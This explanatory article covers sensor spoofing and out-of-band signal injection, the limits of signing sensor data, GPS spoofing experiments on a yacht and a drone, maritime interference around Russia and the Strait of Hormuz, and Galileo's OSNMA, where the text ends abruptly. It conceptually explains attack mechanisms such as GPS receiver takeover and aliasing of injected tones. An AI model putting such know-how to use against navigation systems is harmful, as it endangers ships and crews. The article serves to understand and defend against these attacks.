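# Sensor spoofing and signal injection before data is signed

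## What a signature on a sensor reading covers

Sensor spoofing means making a sensor report a plausible but false value. Researchers have spoofed satellite navigation receivers, microphones, motion sensors, cameras, meters and lidar (which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses). An attacker can counterfeit the signal the sensor is built to receive, or exploit a hardware imperfection with a different kind of signal, such as laser light aimed at a microphone. Engineers call the second method signal injection.

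A digital signature is a value that a device computes from data with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check which key signed the data and that the data have not changed since. Measurements that a device signs and sends to someone who relies on them are called attested telemetry. Seismic stations that watch for nuclear tests produce it, researchers have built it into phones, and there are proposals to use it for AI chips and data centers. The device signs a string of numbers produced by a chain of analog parts, and no key protects those parts, which is why spoofing matters to anyone who relies on the measurements.

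### One reading, from force to signature

Suppose an accelerometer on a truck carrying fragile cargo sends signed readings to an insurer. The accelerometer is a MEMS sensor, with microscopic moving parts etched in silicon. When the driver brakes, a tiny mass inside the sensor shifts relative to its frame. The transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, converts that displacement into a weak voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, and a filter removes the fast fluctuations that the designer regards as noise. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then samples the voltage at fixed intervals, say 1,000 times a second, and turns each sample into a number. Firmware scales the number into units of acceleration and attaches the time. A protected part of the processor, which holds the secret key, signs the result only after all these steps.

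In 2020 Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, wrote this chain down as a series of functions. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for survey papers in computer security.) The part numbered *i* takes in a legitimate signal xᵢ and some noise nᵢ, and puts out

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ),

which becomes the input of the next part. An attacker adds a signal aᵢ of their own at one or more stages, where it mixes with the noise. The output is a single voltage, with nothing in it to show how much came from the braking truck and how much from somebody's loudspeaker. Each component in a typical design treats whatever arrives as valid, an arrangement that Yan and colleagues call a "chain of blind trust".

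The signature comes after all of this, but it still provides useful protection. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, wrote that authentication aims to identify the source of a message and establish that nobody has since altered, repeated or delayed it. If the insurer's check succeeds, whoever signed those exact bytes had the key. The trucking firm cannot turn a hard stop into a gentle one by editing the log afterward, and an outsider without the key cannot send readings in the truck's name. A time or counter value inside the signed bytes also exposes a replay, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later.

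Signature verification uses the bytes, the signature and the public key, but not the truck's motion. If a loudspeaker near the truck on a quiet stretch of road makes the sensor produce the same bytes as a hard stop, verification succeeds in both cases. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) describes the conversion of a physical quantity into an analog signal as a process that "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". Cryptography works on digital data, and the signal has not yet been digitized at that point.

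A natural response is to move the key as close to the transducer as possible. Manufacturers can put the sensor, the ADC and a microcontroller into one chip with only a digital interface, and cryptography can then protect the data once it leaves the chip. This removes the exposed wires where someone could substitute a voltage. But the transducer is still open to interference, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that sound at the right frequency has disturbed gyroscopes and accelerometers integrated in this way.

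### Three ways to get a misleading reading signed

Even if the signing key is safe and the firmware has not been tampered with, an attacker can get a misleading reading signed in three ways. In-band spoofing uses the kind of signal the sensor is built to receive, such as a false navigation signal sent to a GPS receiver. Out-of-band injection uses a signal the sensor is not meant to respond to. With staged surroundings, someone arranges real conditions at the sensor so that a correct reading is misleading.

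The standard example of staging is holding a hairdryer to a thermocouple to get a high reading. Yan and colleagues point out that the reading still reflects the temperature near the sensor. The mistake is to infer the temperature of the rest of the room from it. They put two other cases in the same class, fake fingers used on fingerprint readers and melamine added to milk. Melamine raises the milk's nitrogen content, which laboratories measure as a proxy for protein. Improving the thermocouple or the nitrogen test would not help, because both already work correctly. The remedy is to measure something else as well, such as signs of life in the finger or the protein itself.

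Sensor spoofing and signal injection get confused with two other frauds. In the first, someone forges or alters a message after the measurement, as researchers did when they imitated cars' wireless tire-pressure sensors and set off warning lights. In the second, someone steals the signing key and signs invented numbers without using a sensor.

| Method | What the attacker does | Is the value true of conditions at the sensor? | Does a signature stop it? |
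|---|---|---|---|
| In-band spoofing | Sends a counterfeit of the expected kind of signal | No | No |
| Out-of-band injection | Exploits an unintended response of the hardware | No | No |
| Staged surroundings | Changes the real conditions at the sensor | Yes | No |
| Forgery after measurement | Alters or invents the message | Usually not | Yes |
| Key theft | Signs invented data with the genuine key | Usually not | No |

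Forgery is the only attack in the table that signatures were designed to stop, so Giechaskiel and Rasmussen leave it out of their survey. The remedies for key theft protect chips and secrets, and do not address the attacks in the first three rows.

Papers differ on which attacks they include. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude false lidar pulses, because a lidar is supposed to receive laser pulses and the attacker exploits no flaw in the hardware. Yan and colleagues include them, because the lidar then reports obstacles that do not exist. Both choices suit the aims of the studies. For someone who receives signed data, the useful questions are whether the value matches conditions at the sensor and, if it doesn't, whether the false signal was of the kind the sensor is meant to receive, because the answers lead to different fixes. Authenticating the sender may help if an attacker counterfeits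 the expected signal. When the attack is a laser aimed at a microphone, the fix has to be physical because there is no legitimate sender to authenticate.

Replaying a signed message is easily confused with replaying the signal that the sensor measures. A counter in the signed message stops an attacker who resubmits last week's message. It does not stop one who recorded last week's radio signal and plays it at the antenna today, because the receiver will produce a new reading from that signal, with a new counter value and a valid signature.

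### Where signed sensing came from

Signing data at the sensor grew out of arms control. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, one country would place seismometers on another's territory, and the data would travel out over lines that the host country controlled. The monitoring country needed to know that the host had not tampered with the data. The host needed to know that the seismometers were sending only seismic data, so it insisted on being able to read every message.

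Simmons (1985) explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that these demands conflict if there is only one secret key. A host that holds the key in advance can read the messages but can also forge them. A host that receives the key only after each transmission has to let each message pass before reading it. A pair of keys resolves the conflict, since the host can hold the key that decrypts without holding the one that encrypts. Simmons gave the example of a 48-bit measurement to which the sensor appends 16 zeros before encrypting it. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible ciphertexts, only 2⁴⁸ decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a forger who guesses at random succeeds about once in 65,000 (2¹⁶) tries.

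By 1988 Simmons had a scheme in which each party adds its own layer of authentication and needs to trust only the part it contributed, so that a forgery could pass only if all the parties worked together. But *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) assumed that a sound data acquisition system already existed, and that deception could lie only in later manipulation such as forgery, modification or retransmission.

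Steel and concrete protect what the signature does not cover. In the design that Ross Anderson recounts in *Nuclear Command and Control*, engineers fit the seismometers into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and backfill the hole with concrete. The assembly is so solid that the seismometers will probably register any attempt to dig them out, and inspectors also visit at random. The keys raise a subtler problem, because a country might disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official who looked after the key had defected and forged it. The package therefore generates its own keys after both sides have sealed it, so no official ever has them. To guard against hidden functions in the equipment, one side builds several units and the other takes some of them apart.

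The treaty's present network, the International Monitoring System, divides the work the same way. Draelos's 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at every critical station. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) lists the signatures alongside locked vaults with intrusion switches, whose status is sent in the data stream. Analysts also watch each station's background signal for sudden changes and compare its data with the rest of the network. This comparison is hard to defeat because anyone hiding an explosion from one station would also have to hide it from every other station that would have detected it.

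With phones, the person holding the device may be the one who wants to falsify its readings. In *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010), Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman of Microsoft Research observed that users could easily fabricate readings, and they proposed two designs. Both rely on a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that guards keys and records which software the device started. Before each piece of startup code runs, the device computes a short fingerprint of it and combines that fingerprint with the value already in a register on the chip. The chip can sign the register's contents for a remote party, who compares them with the value that the correct software would have produced. This is a form of attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or readings.

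*Trusted sensors* (Saroiu and Wolman, 2014), a patent filed in 2010, describes both designs. One needs no extra hardware. A small isolated program reads the sensor and the clock, has the TPM sign the pair, and hands the result to ordinary apps, which can pass it on but cannot change it undetected. The other puts a signing key into each sensor, so the rest of the phone's software no longer has to be trusted. A secure clock in every sensor would be a burden, so each sensor instead advances a shared counter in the TPM and signs the counter value together with its reading. Suppose a GPS unit signs with counter value c₁, a camera with c₂ and the GPS unit again with c₃. If c₁ < c₂ < c₃ and the two GPS times lie less than a minute apart, the photograph was taken within that minute, provided the GPS signal was genuine.

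Two years later Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors*, warned that signing a reading without regard to the sensor's state "is insufficient and can even be insecure". Some GPS units have a simulated mode in which they report made-up positions, and a signature over such a position is still valid. Their remedy, sensor attestation, signs the sensor's configuration along with the value. For a camera, this includes the flash mode, the exposure and every other setting that affects the picture. The same key also attests to the software that produced the reading. The signature therefore covers the value and the code and settings behind it, but nothing further. Their threat model explicitly excludes key extraction, tampering with the TPM, and holding a lighter next to a temperature sensor. The same limits apply to cameras that sign their images.

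A secure processor will sign false data if it accepts a trusted sensor's output without checking it. Secure systems are often built on the assumption that trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole, but even a program without bugs computes the wrong answer from a wrong input. Methods developed for random faults do not fully apply to attacks, because an attacker chooses when an error occurs and what value it takes, and can wait until testing is over. Engineers should therefore expect any one sensor to report false values at some point, and should give the software something to check the values against, such as a second sensor that works on a different physical principle.

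### How the wrong signal gets in

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, sorts unintended sensor responses into two types. In an out-of-range response, a sensor reacts to the kind of signal it was built to measure, but at an amplitude or frequency beyond its design limits, as when a microphone made for audible sound picks up ultrasound. In a cross-field response, it reacts to a different kind of signal, as when the same microphone picks up a laser beam. Out-of-band injection includes attacks that cause either type of response.

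Attack routes that cross from one form of energy to another can be found by drawing a grid with seven forms (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) along both axes. Each cell stands for a conversion from one form to another, and an attack exists wherever a path of usable conversions ends in an electrical signal. Laser light on a microphone goes from optical to thermal to mechanical to electrical. Sound on an accelerometer takes a shorter path, from acoustic to mechanical to electrical. The accelerometer contains a microscopic mass on springs, and a tone close to their natural frequency makes the mass swing widely even though the device is standing still. Wires also pick up radio waves, most efficiently when their length is close to a quarter of the wavelength.

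The injected signal then passes through the sensor's amplifiers, filters and converters. It typically oscillates thousands of times a second or faster, far above the frequencies the sensor is meant to report. To do more than jam the sensor, the attacker has to turn the signal into a slowly changing, believable reading. Imperfections in these components can do this through saturation, nonlinearity and aliasing.

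**Saturation.** An amplifier cannot put out more than its supply voltage allows. Above some input xₘₐₓ the output stays at a constant c:

f(x) = c for x ≥ xₘₐₓ.

A sine wave centered on zero has an average of zero. An amplifier that clips both sides equally adds frequencies to the wave but leaves the average unchanged, while one that clips only the top lowers the average. If the whole upper half of a wave of amplitude A is missing, the average falls to −A/π, or about −0.32A. One-sided clipping thus turns a fast vibration into a steady offset, which appears in an accelerometer's output as constant acceleration.

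**Nonlinearity.** No real transducer or amplifier multiplies its input by a perfectly constant factor. A better description is

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …,

where designers try to keep a₂ and the later coefficients small. The squared term is the important one. Suppose an attacker takes a carrier, a wave cos ωt too high for anyone to hear, and varies its strength in step with a message m(t), which is how AM radio works. The transmitted signal is

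s(t) = [1 + m(t)] cos ωt.

It contains only frequencies close to the carrier, so a person in the room hears nothing. Squaring it, and using the identity cos² ωt = ½ + ½ cos 2ωt, gives

s² = ½[1 + m(t)]² + ½[1 + m(t)]² cos 2ωt.

The second part sits around twice the carrier frequency, where the filter removes most of it. The first part multiplies out to

½ + m(t) + ½m(t)².

The resulting signal contains the message at its original low frequency, along with a constant and some distortion. For a message tone of strength 0.2, the unwanted tone at twice its frequency has a strength of 0.01, a twentieth of the message's. The microphone's own electronics have recovered the message as a radio receiver would, and the ADC gets a voltage much like one a voice would have produced.

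**Aliasing.** An ADC that takes ωₛ samples a second can represent only frequencies below ωₛ/2. A faster signal does not vanish. It turns up in the samples at the lower frequency

ωₐ = |ω − kωₛ|, where k is ω/ωₛ rounded to the nearest whole number.

If a 5,003 Hz tone reaches the truck's ADC, which takes 1,000 samples a second, then ω/ωₛ is 5.003, k is 5, and the tone appears at |5,003 − 5,000| = 3 Hz. Between samples, the wave completes 5.003 cycles. The five full cycles bring it back to where it was, so each sample is only 0.003 of a cycle further along than the last, which adds up to three cycles a second. The samples are identical to those of a true 3 Hz oscillation. That is slow enough to pass for the truck body rocking on its suspension, and no software downstream of the ADC can distinguish the tone from real rocking using the samples alone. A tone of exactly 5,000 Hz would appear as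 a constant.

Engineers put a low-pass filter in front of the ADC to prevent aliasing, but the filter only weakens frequencies above its cutoff. Even if it cuts a tone to a thousandth of its strength, what remains is usable if the tone was strong enough to begin with, and resonance in the transducer can supply much of that strength. In the published attacks on motion sensors, the mass resonates, the amplifier may clip, the filter lets part of the signal through, and the ADC then turns what remains into a slow signal.

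Such attacks are not easy. As of 2019, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen could find no publicly reported case outside a laboratory. According to Xiao and colleagues, an attacker who uses sound against motion sensors has to know the target's resonant frequency, and radio injection usually works only at short range and with bulky, expensive equipment. They also observe that ordinary radio interference rarely disturbs MEMS transducers, and suppose that the parts are too small to act as antennas at those wavelengths. Heat could conceivably be used, but nobody has yet done so because it travels poorly and changes slowly.

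Sensors still reach the market with these unintended responses unnoticed because of how manufacturers test them. An accuracy test applies known values within the rated range and compares the output with them, so an accelerometer can pass without ever being exposed to a 5 kHz tone. Electromagnetic compatibility tests do expose equipment to interference, but only in specified frequency bands, and an attacker can pick a frequency outside them. Data sheets typically omit the unintended responses.

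A designer also cannot fix everything in advance, because real components always have some nonlinearity and leakage. Xiao and colleagues advise concentrating on the responses that are efficient enough to exploit. Even a thorough test of the sensor by itself may miss such a response. System developers told the researchers about MEMS vibration sensors that gave inaccurate readings when mounted at certain places on a computer's motherboard, because the system had its own resonant frequencies.

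## False satellite navigation signals sent to ships and drones

False satellite navigation signals are the standard example of in-band spoofing because they use the same frequency, code and format as real ones. They are common outside the laboratory and have disrupted the navigation of well over a thousand ships since 2016.

### How a receiver finds its position

GPS is the best known of the satellite navigation systems (GNSS), which also include Europe's Galileo and Russia's GLONASS. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and continuously broadcasts a code, which is a fixed pattern of pulses, along with the time and details of its orbit. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it matches the incoming one. The shift shows how long the signal seems to have been traveling, which is about 0.07 seconds for a satellite 20,000 kilometers away. The receiver multiplies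 this time by the speed of light to get a distance.

Every distance comes out wrong by the same amount, because the receiver's cheap quartz clock is never quite in step with the atomic clocks. Engineers therefore call the result a pseudorange. For satellite number *i* it is

ρᵢ = |r − sᵢ| + cb + εᵢ,

where r is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light, b is the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead, and εᵢ stands for noise and for delays in the atmosphere. The position has three coordinates, so together with b there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites to find them. The solution gives the time as well as the place, which is why power grids and telephone networks use GPS as a clock.

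Light travels 299,792,458 meters in a second, so an error of one microsecond in a signal's arrival time changes its pseudorange by about 300 meters. If an attacker delays every signal by the same microsecond, the whole delay goes into b when the receiver solves the equations, so the position stays correct and the clock is a microsecond off. To move the position, the attacker has to shift the signals by different amounts. For a false position 30 meters east of the true one, the counterfeit signal for a satellite low in the eastern sky must arrive 0.1 microseconds early, the one for a satellite low in the west 0.1 microseconds late, and the one for a satellite directly overhead on time. These pseudoranges fit the equations as well as the genuine ones do, so the receiver finds no inconsistency among them.

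False signals can make a device sign a false position and a false timestamp if it takes both from the same receiver.

### Taking over a receiver

Satellite signals reach the ground at around 10⁻¹⁶ watts, which is weaker than the background noise. A receiver can pick them out only by matching them against a known code. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter one kilometer away needs roughly a 400-millionth of the satellite's power for its signal to arrive equally strong.

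Weak signals are easy to drown out, and civil signals are also easy to copy. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that this is because public documents specify their codes and formats, most of the data they carry is predictable, and nothing in a traditional civil signal shows who sent it. Military GPS signals, by contrast, are designed to be unpredictable. Galileo has begun to authenticate some of its civil data, but many ships could not use this. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, estimated in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* that ships' receivers are perhaps 15 years out of date.

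A receiver follows each satellite with a tracking loop, which keeps adjusting the receiver's own copy of the satellite's code to keep it aligned with the incoming one. In a takeover, the attacker first produces counterfeit signals that match the genuine ones, as they arrive at the target's antenna, to within a few meters. The receiver still reports the right position. The attacker then makes the counterfeits slightly stronger than the genuine signals, so that the loops lock onto them. Finally, the attacker gradually shifts the timing of the counterfeits and the loops follow, so the receiver keeps its fix and its reported position changes without jumping.

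Jamming is much simpler. A jammer covers the signals with noise, and the crew can see that the receiver has lost its position. Much of the spoofing in the field falls between jamming and a takeover. An attacker broadcasts strong counterfeit signals over a region without matching them to any one ship's position. Receivers switch from the satellite signals to the counterfeits, so their reported positions jump by kilometers, and dozens of ships can appear to be at the same airport.

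*GNSS-WASP*, by Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, proposes a subtler wide-area attack, in which several synchronized transmitters shift the calculated position of every receiver in an area without tracking any of them. The calculated positions preserve the true distances between receivers, so drones that compared positions would find no inconsistency.

### The yacht experiment

In June 2013 Bhatti and Humphreys tried to take over the GPS receivers on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-meter yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. They brought the spoofer aboard with the captain's consent. One antenna on the upper deck, toward the stern, received the genuine signals, and another sent counterfeits toward the yacht's GPS antennas above the bridge. The crew steered a series of straight courses and made a correction whenever the ship seemed to drift more than 200 meters to either side.

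The counterfeits slowly overpowered the genuine signals. According to UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, no alarm went off, because the ship's GPS units could not distinguish the false signals from real ones. The spoofer then made the yacht appear to drift sideways. If e is the ship's true distance from its planned line and d is the false offset, the chart shows

e − d.

A crew that keeps the displayed distance near zero therefore keeps the true distance from the line, e, near the spoofed shift, d. When the yacht seemed to slip to the left, the crew steered right until the chart showed it back on its line. The yacht was then to the right of the line by the distance the spoofer had shifted its reported position. At 15 knots, canceling a sideways drift of half a meter per second takes a heading change of only about four degrees. Humphreys recalled that everyone aboard could feel the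 ship turn while the chart showed a straight track.

The false drift began at half a meter per second, about the speed of a one-knot current. When the offset reached 200 meters, the experimenters raised the rate to 2 meters per second. They stopped increasing the offset at 700 meters, and the yacht continued parallel to the course on its chart.

Crews attribute such a steady false drift to wind and currents, because they usually measure the effect of both by comparing GPS with dead reckoning. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed through the water. A second GPS unit does not help, because it receives the same counterfeit signals. Radar can reveal the error near a coast, but Bhatti and Humphreys note that radar echoes often line up poorly with the chart even on a normal day, and that many crews do not try the comparison or would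 not trust it.

Crews have trusted a wrong GPS display even without an attacker. In June 1995, the GPS antenna cable of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, and nobody on the bridge noticed. The ship drifted 31 kilometers off course during the voyage. The crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket. Manufacturers have since made the loss of GPS signals easier to notice on the bridge, but these warnings don't reveal a takeover by false signals, because the receiver never loses its signal.

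Bhatti and Humphreys also designed a detector that looks for false drifts. It predicts the ship's position by dead reckoning, allowing for currents and wind that vary at random within realistic limits, and then compares the prediction with a GPS fix. From the gap ν between them (one number for north and one for east) it computes

q = νᵀS⁻¹ν,

where S describes how large such gaps normally are. In effect, q is the square of the gap, measured in units of its usual size. An alarm sounds if q passes a threshold, which they set so that a false alarm would come about once a month.

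The interval between comparisons is hard to choose. If it is only a few seconds, a slow false drift moves the position too little to stand out from the effect of a current. If it is hours, the attacker can finish before the next comparison. For a ship that has to stay within 3 kilometers of its line, the best interval was about 100 minutes. Even then, the hardest drift to catch had a 67 percent chance of carrying the ship past its limit undetected. That chance was close to zero with a limit of 7 kilometers or more, so the detector is useful in the open ocean. It rose above 90 percent with a limit of 400 meters or less, which makes the detector nearly useless on the way into a harbor.

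The yacht's data matched the theory. Bhatti and Humphreys set a limit of 200 meters and an interval of 250 seconds, which gave the worst attack about a 90 percent chance of success. A drift of half a meter per second covers 200 meters in under seven minutes, so the detector has time for only one or two comparisons. They ran the detector on the logged data with five different starting times. It missed the slow drift all five times and caught the faster one before the ship was 700 meters off in four of the five. They doubt that any detector could do much better with GPS and a modern ship's usual instruments.

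Two features of the test affect how far its results generalize. The yacht's speed log was out of order, so the detector assumed a constant 15 knots. The spoofer was also aboard, close to its target, and had constant access to the ship's true position. An attacker on another vessel would have to track the ship, which Bhatti and Humphreys consider routine with radar, and transmit false signals to its antennas from a distance, which they did not test.

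### The drone experiment

A year earlier the same laboratory had sent false signals to a drone from farther away. The team tested its spoofer on June 19, 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter about five feet long and weighing about 10 pounds, similar to those used by police forces. It hovered 60 feet above the desert, 620 meters from the transmitter on a hilltop.

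The spoofer captured the drone's receiver immediately and then sent signals indicating a false motion. The flight controller responded by moving the drone the opposite way. In the last three runs, the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so it dropped toward the ground until a safety pilot took over.

The drone dropped even though it took its height from an altimeter rather than GPS. Its software used the vertical speed reported by GPS to predict the next height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. A false GPS speed could therefore affect a height estimate that seemed to depend only on the altimeter. Combining several sensors into one estimate, known as sensor fusion, does not by itself protect the result from false signals.

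The experiment showed short-term control in three dimensions, which is all Shepard and colleagues claimed. Once the false signals had replaced the genuine ones, the autopilot no longer had the drone's true position, so the spoofer's operator had to fly the drone and needed to know its position to within meters at every moment. Steering it along a chosen path would also have required a model of how its controller reacts and a good guess at its intended destination. Making a drone crash is much easier, as is merely disrupting its navigation, which does not require the false signals to match the genuine ones.

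The test therefore only modestly supports Iran's claim that it landed a CIA drone in December 2011 by spoofing its GPS. Shepard and colleagues called the claim highly questionable because such a drone should have been using the encrypted military signals.

### Interference at sea

Most of what is known about spoofing at sea comes from ships' broadcasts. International rules require passenger ships, and other vessels above 300 gross tons, to carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The transponder regularly transmits the ship's identity, course, speed and position, which normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver. If spoofing gives the receiver a false position, the transponder broadcasts it to every ship and tracking service in range.

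Humphreys dates the first spoofing seen in the wild to 2016, when Russia began using it around places that President Vladimir Putin visited, probably to protect against drones. The first large case to become public was in June 2017, when the tanker Atria was anchored off the Russian Black Sea port of Novorossiysk but its GPS placed it at Gelendzhik Airport, 20 nautical miles away. Receivers on at least two dozen other vessels gave the same location. Goward's *Russian GPS spoofing threatens safety of navigation* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS later found almost 10,000 instances of spoofing over two years, affecting more than 1,300 vessels. Most of the ships were in Russian waters.

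Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, made the first worldwide count, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their program predicted each ship's next position from its previous motion. It flagged reports that placed a ship on land or more than 5 kilometers from the prediction, or that implied a speed above 60 knots. Since a broken transponder affects only one ship, the program then searched for places where many ships had flagged reports at the same time, and found 31 hotspots. In the Black Sea alone, between 902 and 2,297 vessels were affected, depending on how strict the criteria were.

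Independent reports of spoofing exist for 13 of the hotspots. For another nine, Raymaker and colleagues rely on the shape of the tracks, such as straight lines and near-perfect circles that many ships appear to follow together. They call the evidence for the remaining nine only suggestive. The hotspots without outside confirmation deserve some caution, because *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), another analysis of AIS data, found that data errors such as sudden jumps back to port can pass similar filters.

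The count also leaves out careful attacks. The largest offset in the yacht experiment was 700 meters, far below the 5-kilometer threshold, and the experiment affected only one ship. The field record includes only spoofing crude enough to notice, so nobody knows how much subtler spoofing there is.

Two accidents in 2025 are often attributed to interference, though the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea on May 10, on its way to Jeddah, and was stuck for more than five weeks. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that collects reports from merchant ships, had warned of GPS interference in the area lasting several hours, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. The law firm HFW says the false positions put the ship too far south, and at one point 80 kilometers inland. IMarEST (2025),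 a professional body for marine engineers, reported that two tracking companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, had concluded that interference was the likely cause.

Raymaker and colleagues reported that in January 2025 other ships in the same waters had appeared to move along a line at the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's false track, to the fifth decimal place. This match makes it almost certain that someone was spoofing receivers there. The spoofing probably caused the grounding, but this is less certain because tracking data do not show what the crew saw on the bridge or how they reacted.

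The case is much weaker for the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn, which collided and caught fire off the United Arab Emirates on June 17, 2025. There was interference in the area, but nobody has shown that it caused the collision. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* cites active interference and a sharp right turn by the Front Eagle just before the impact. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships on security in the region, was receiving reports of heavy interference from around the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, according to its *Update 007* (2025). But the disturbance Lloyd's List reported in the Front Eagle's own AIS signal came more than 24 hours before the collision. The ship's owner called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict. In a preliminary finding, the Emirati energy ministry blamed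 a misjudgment by one of the vessels, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025).

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Interference around the strait rose sharply after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 10 JMIC reported more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in 24 hours, according to gCaptain. RICS's *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026) reports that by later in March, 655 vessels had experienced 1,735 disruptions since the start of the war, most lasting three to four hours. In April the Irish broadcaster RTÉ put the number of affected vessels above 1,100. These totals include both jamming and spoofing, and one ship can account for many disruptions.

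On tracking maps, stationary ships seemed to travel in large circles. Humphreys suspects the circle is just the default pattern of some cheap spoofing devices. He is "quite certain" that Iran was responsible, although some of the interference near the Emirates and Oman may have come from defensive systems.

An experienced crew soon notices when the chart display wrongly shows its ship circling over land, and can navigate by radar and by eye instead. Other traffic is the greater problem. In peacetime, 130 to 150 vessels a day pass through the strait, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest. When they all broadcast false positions, a captain cannot tell from the display where the other ships are, and a loaded supertanker takes kilometers to slow down.

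Falling back on older methods is also difficult. In a January 2026 report, summarized in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), the Royal Institute of Navigation found that radars, radios, ships' clocks and speed logs often take data from the GPS receiver without needing it for their main purpose. Bhatti and Humphreys's detector uses the speed log as an independent check on GPS, but a log connected in this way may no longer be independent.

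By August the interference had eased but not ended. On August 7 UKMTO said that reports of interference were below their March peak and judged missiles and drones the greater danger (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). On September 24 JMIC (2026) rated the threat in the strait as severe and noted that interference persisted. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (Harding, 2026) reported that in mid-November interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. That figure probably covers a much wider area than the strait, since JMIC (2026) reported on November 12 that about 34 ships a day were passing through with American help, plus a handful of others. *Swedish Club Urges Ships to Avoid Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reported that on November 24 the Swedish Club, a marine insurer, advised owners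 against all non-essential passages because of persistent interference, attacks and congestion.

### False broadcasts and the phantom tanker

A ship's crew can broadcast a false position while knowing exactly where the ship is, so a false position on a tracking map does not prove that anyone deceived the ship's receiver. Raymaker and colleagues describe the Hyperion, a tanker under sanctions for carrying Russian oil, whose AIS signal placed it on land near Vladivostok. Other ships on the same route at the same time showed nothing unusual, so the false position almost certainly came from the Hyperion itself. Raymaker's team found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that probably did the same. Switching the transponder off would have been simpler, but insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign. False positions mislead only distant observers, since people in the port can see the ship.

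On Sunday, November 22, 2026, a ship listed as a very large Iranian oil tanker named Khat Shekan ("Line Breaker") appeared on MarineTraffic and some other tracking sites, apparently leaving the Persian Gulf for China with a full cargo. By Monday its signals placed it beyond the American naval blockade, which no Iranian tanker had passed since July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the vessel had no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for its whole working life, and no recorded voyages before that Sunday. A search for its radio identity in the organization's database also found nothing. Analysts concluded that the position was very likely false and that the tanker might not exist.

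AIS messages carry no signatures. If each registered ship signed its messages with its own key, whoever invented the Khat Shekan would have had no valid key, and tracking sites could have rejected the first message. Signatures would also hinder smugglers who use the identity of a scrapped ship. The protection would depend on who issues the keys, because a government that wanted a phantom tanker could register one and give it a key.

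Signatures would be less effective against the Hyperion, because its operators control the transponder. If they can feed it a false position before it signs the message, the signature will still verify. The identification messages that drones broadcast have the same problem.

Signing a ship's position messages would not expose a false track if the ship is genuine but its receiver has been deceived. The MSC Antonia was a real vessel with its own identity, and by all accounts its transponder passed on the positions from its GPS unit. If it had signed every message, each point on the false track would have passed verification, including the one 80 kilometers inland.

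## Authenticated satellite signals and the relay problem

Satellites can make navigation signals harder to counterfeit by authenticating the data they broadcast. Galileo has done so since July 24, 2025, through a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). But a receiver calculates its position from both the data and the time they arrive, and an attacker can change the arrival time without altering the data.

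### How OSNMA works

Galileo's engineers chose an authentication scheme in which the satellites publish each key soon after using it. They could not give every receiver the same secret key, because anyone who extracted it from one receiver could forge messages to all the others. Ordinary digital signatures avoid that problem, but they are longer than the codes in the chosen scheme, and Galileo had only 40 bits to spare in every two seconds of its signal.

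Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix*, describe the sequence, which runs in blocks of 30 seconds. A satellite begins by sending its navigation message, which gives its orbit, its clock error and the time. In the next block it sends several tags. Each tag is a message authentication code, a short number computed from the message with a key K that is still secret:

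tag = first 40 bits of MAC(K, message, satellite, time).

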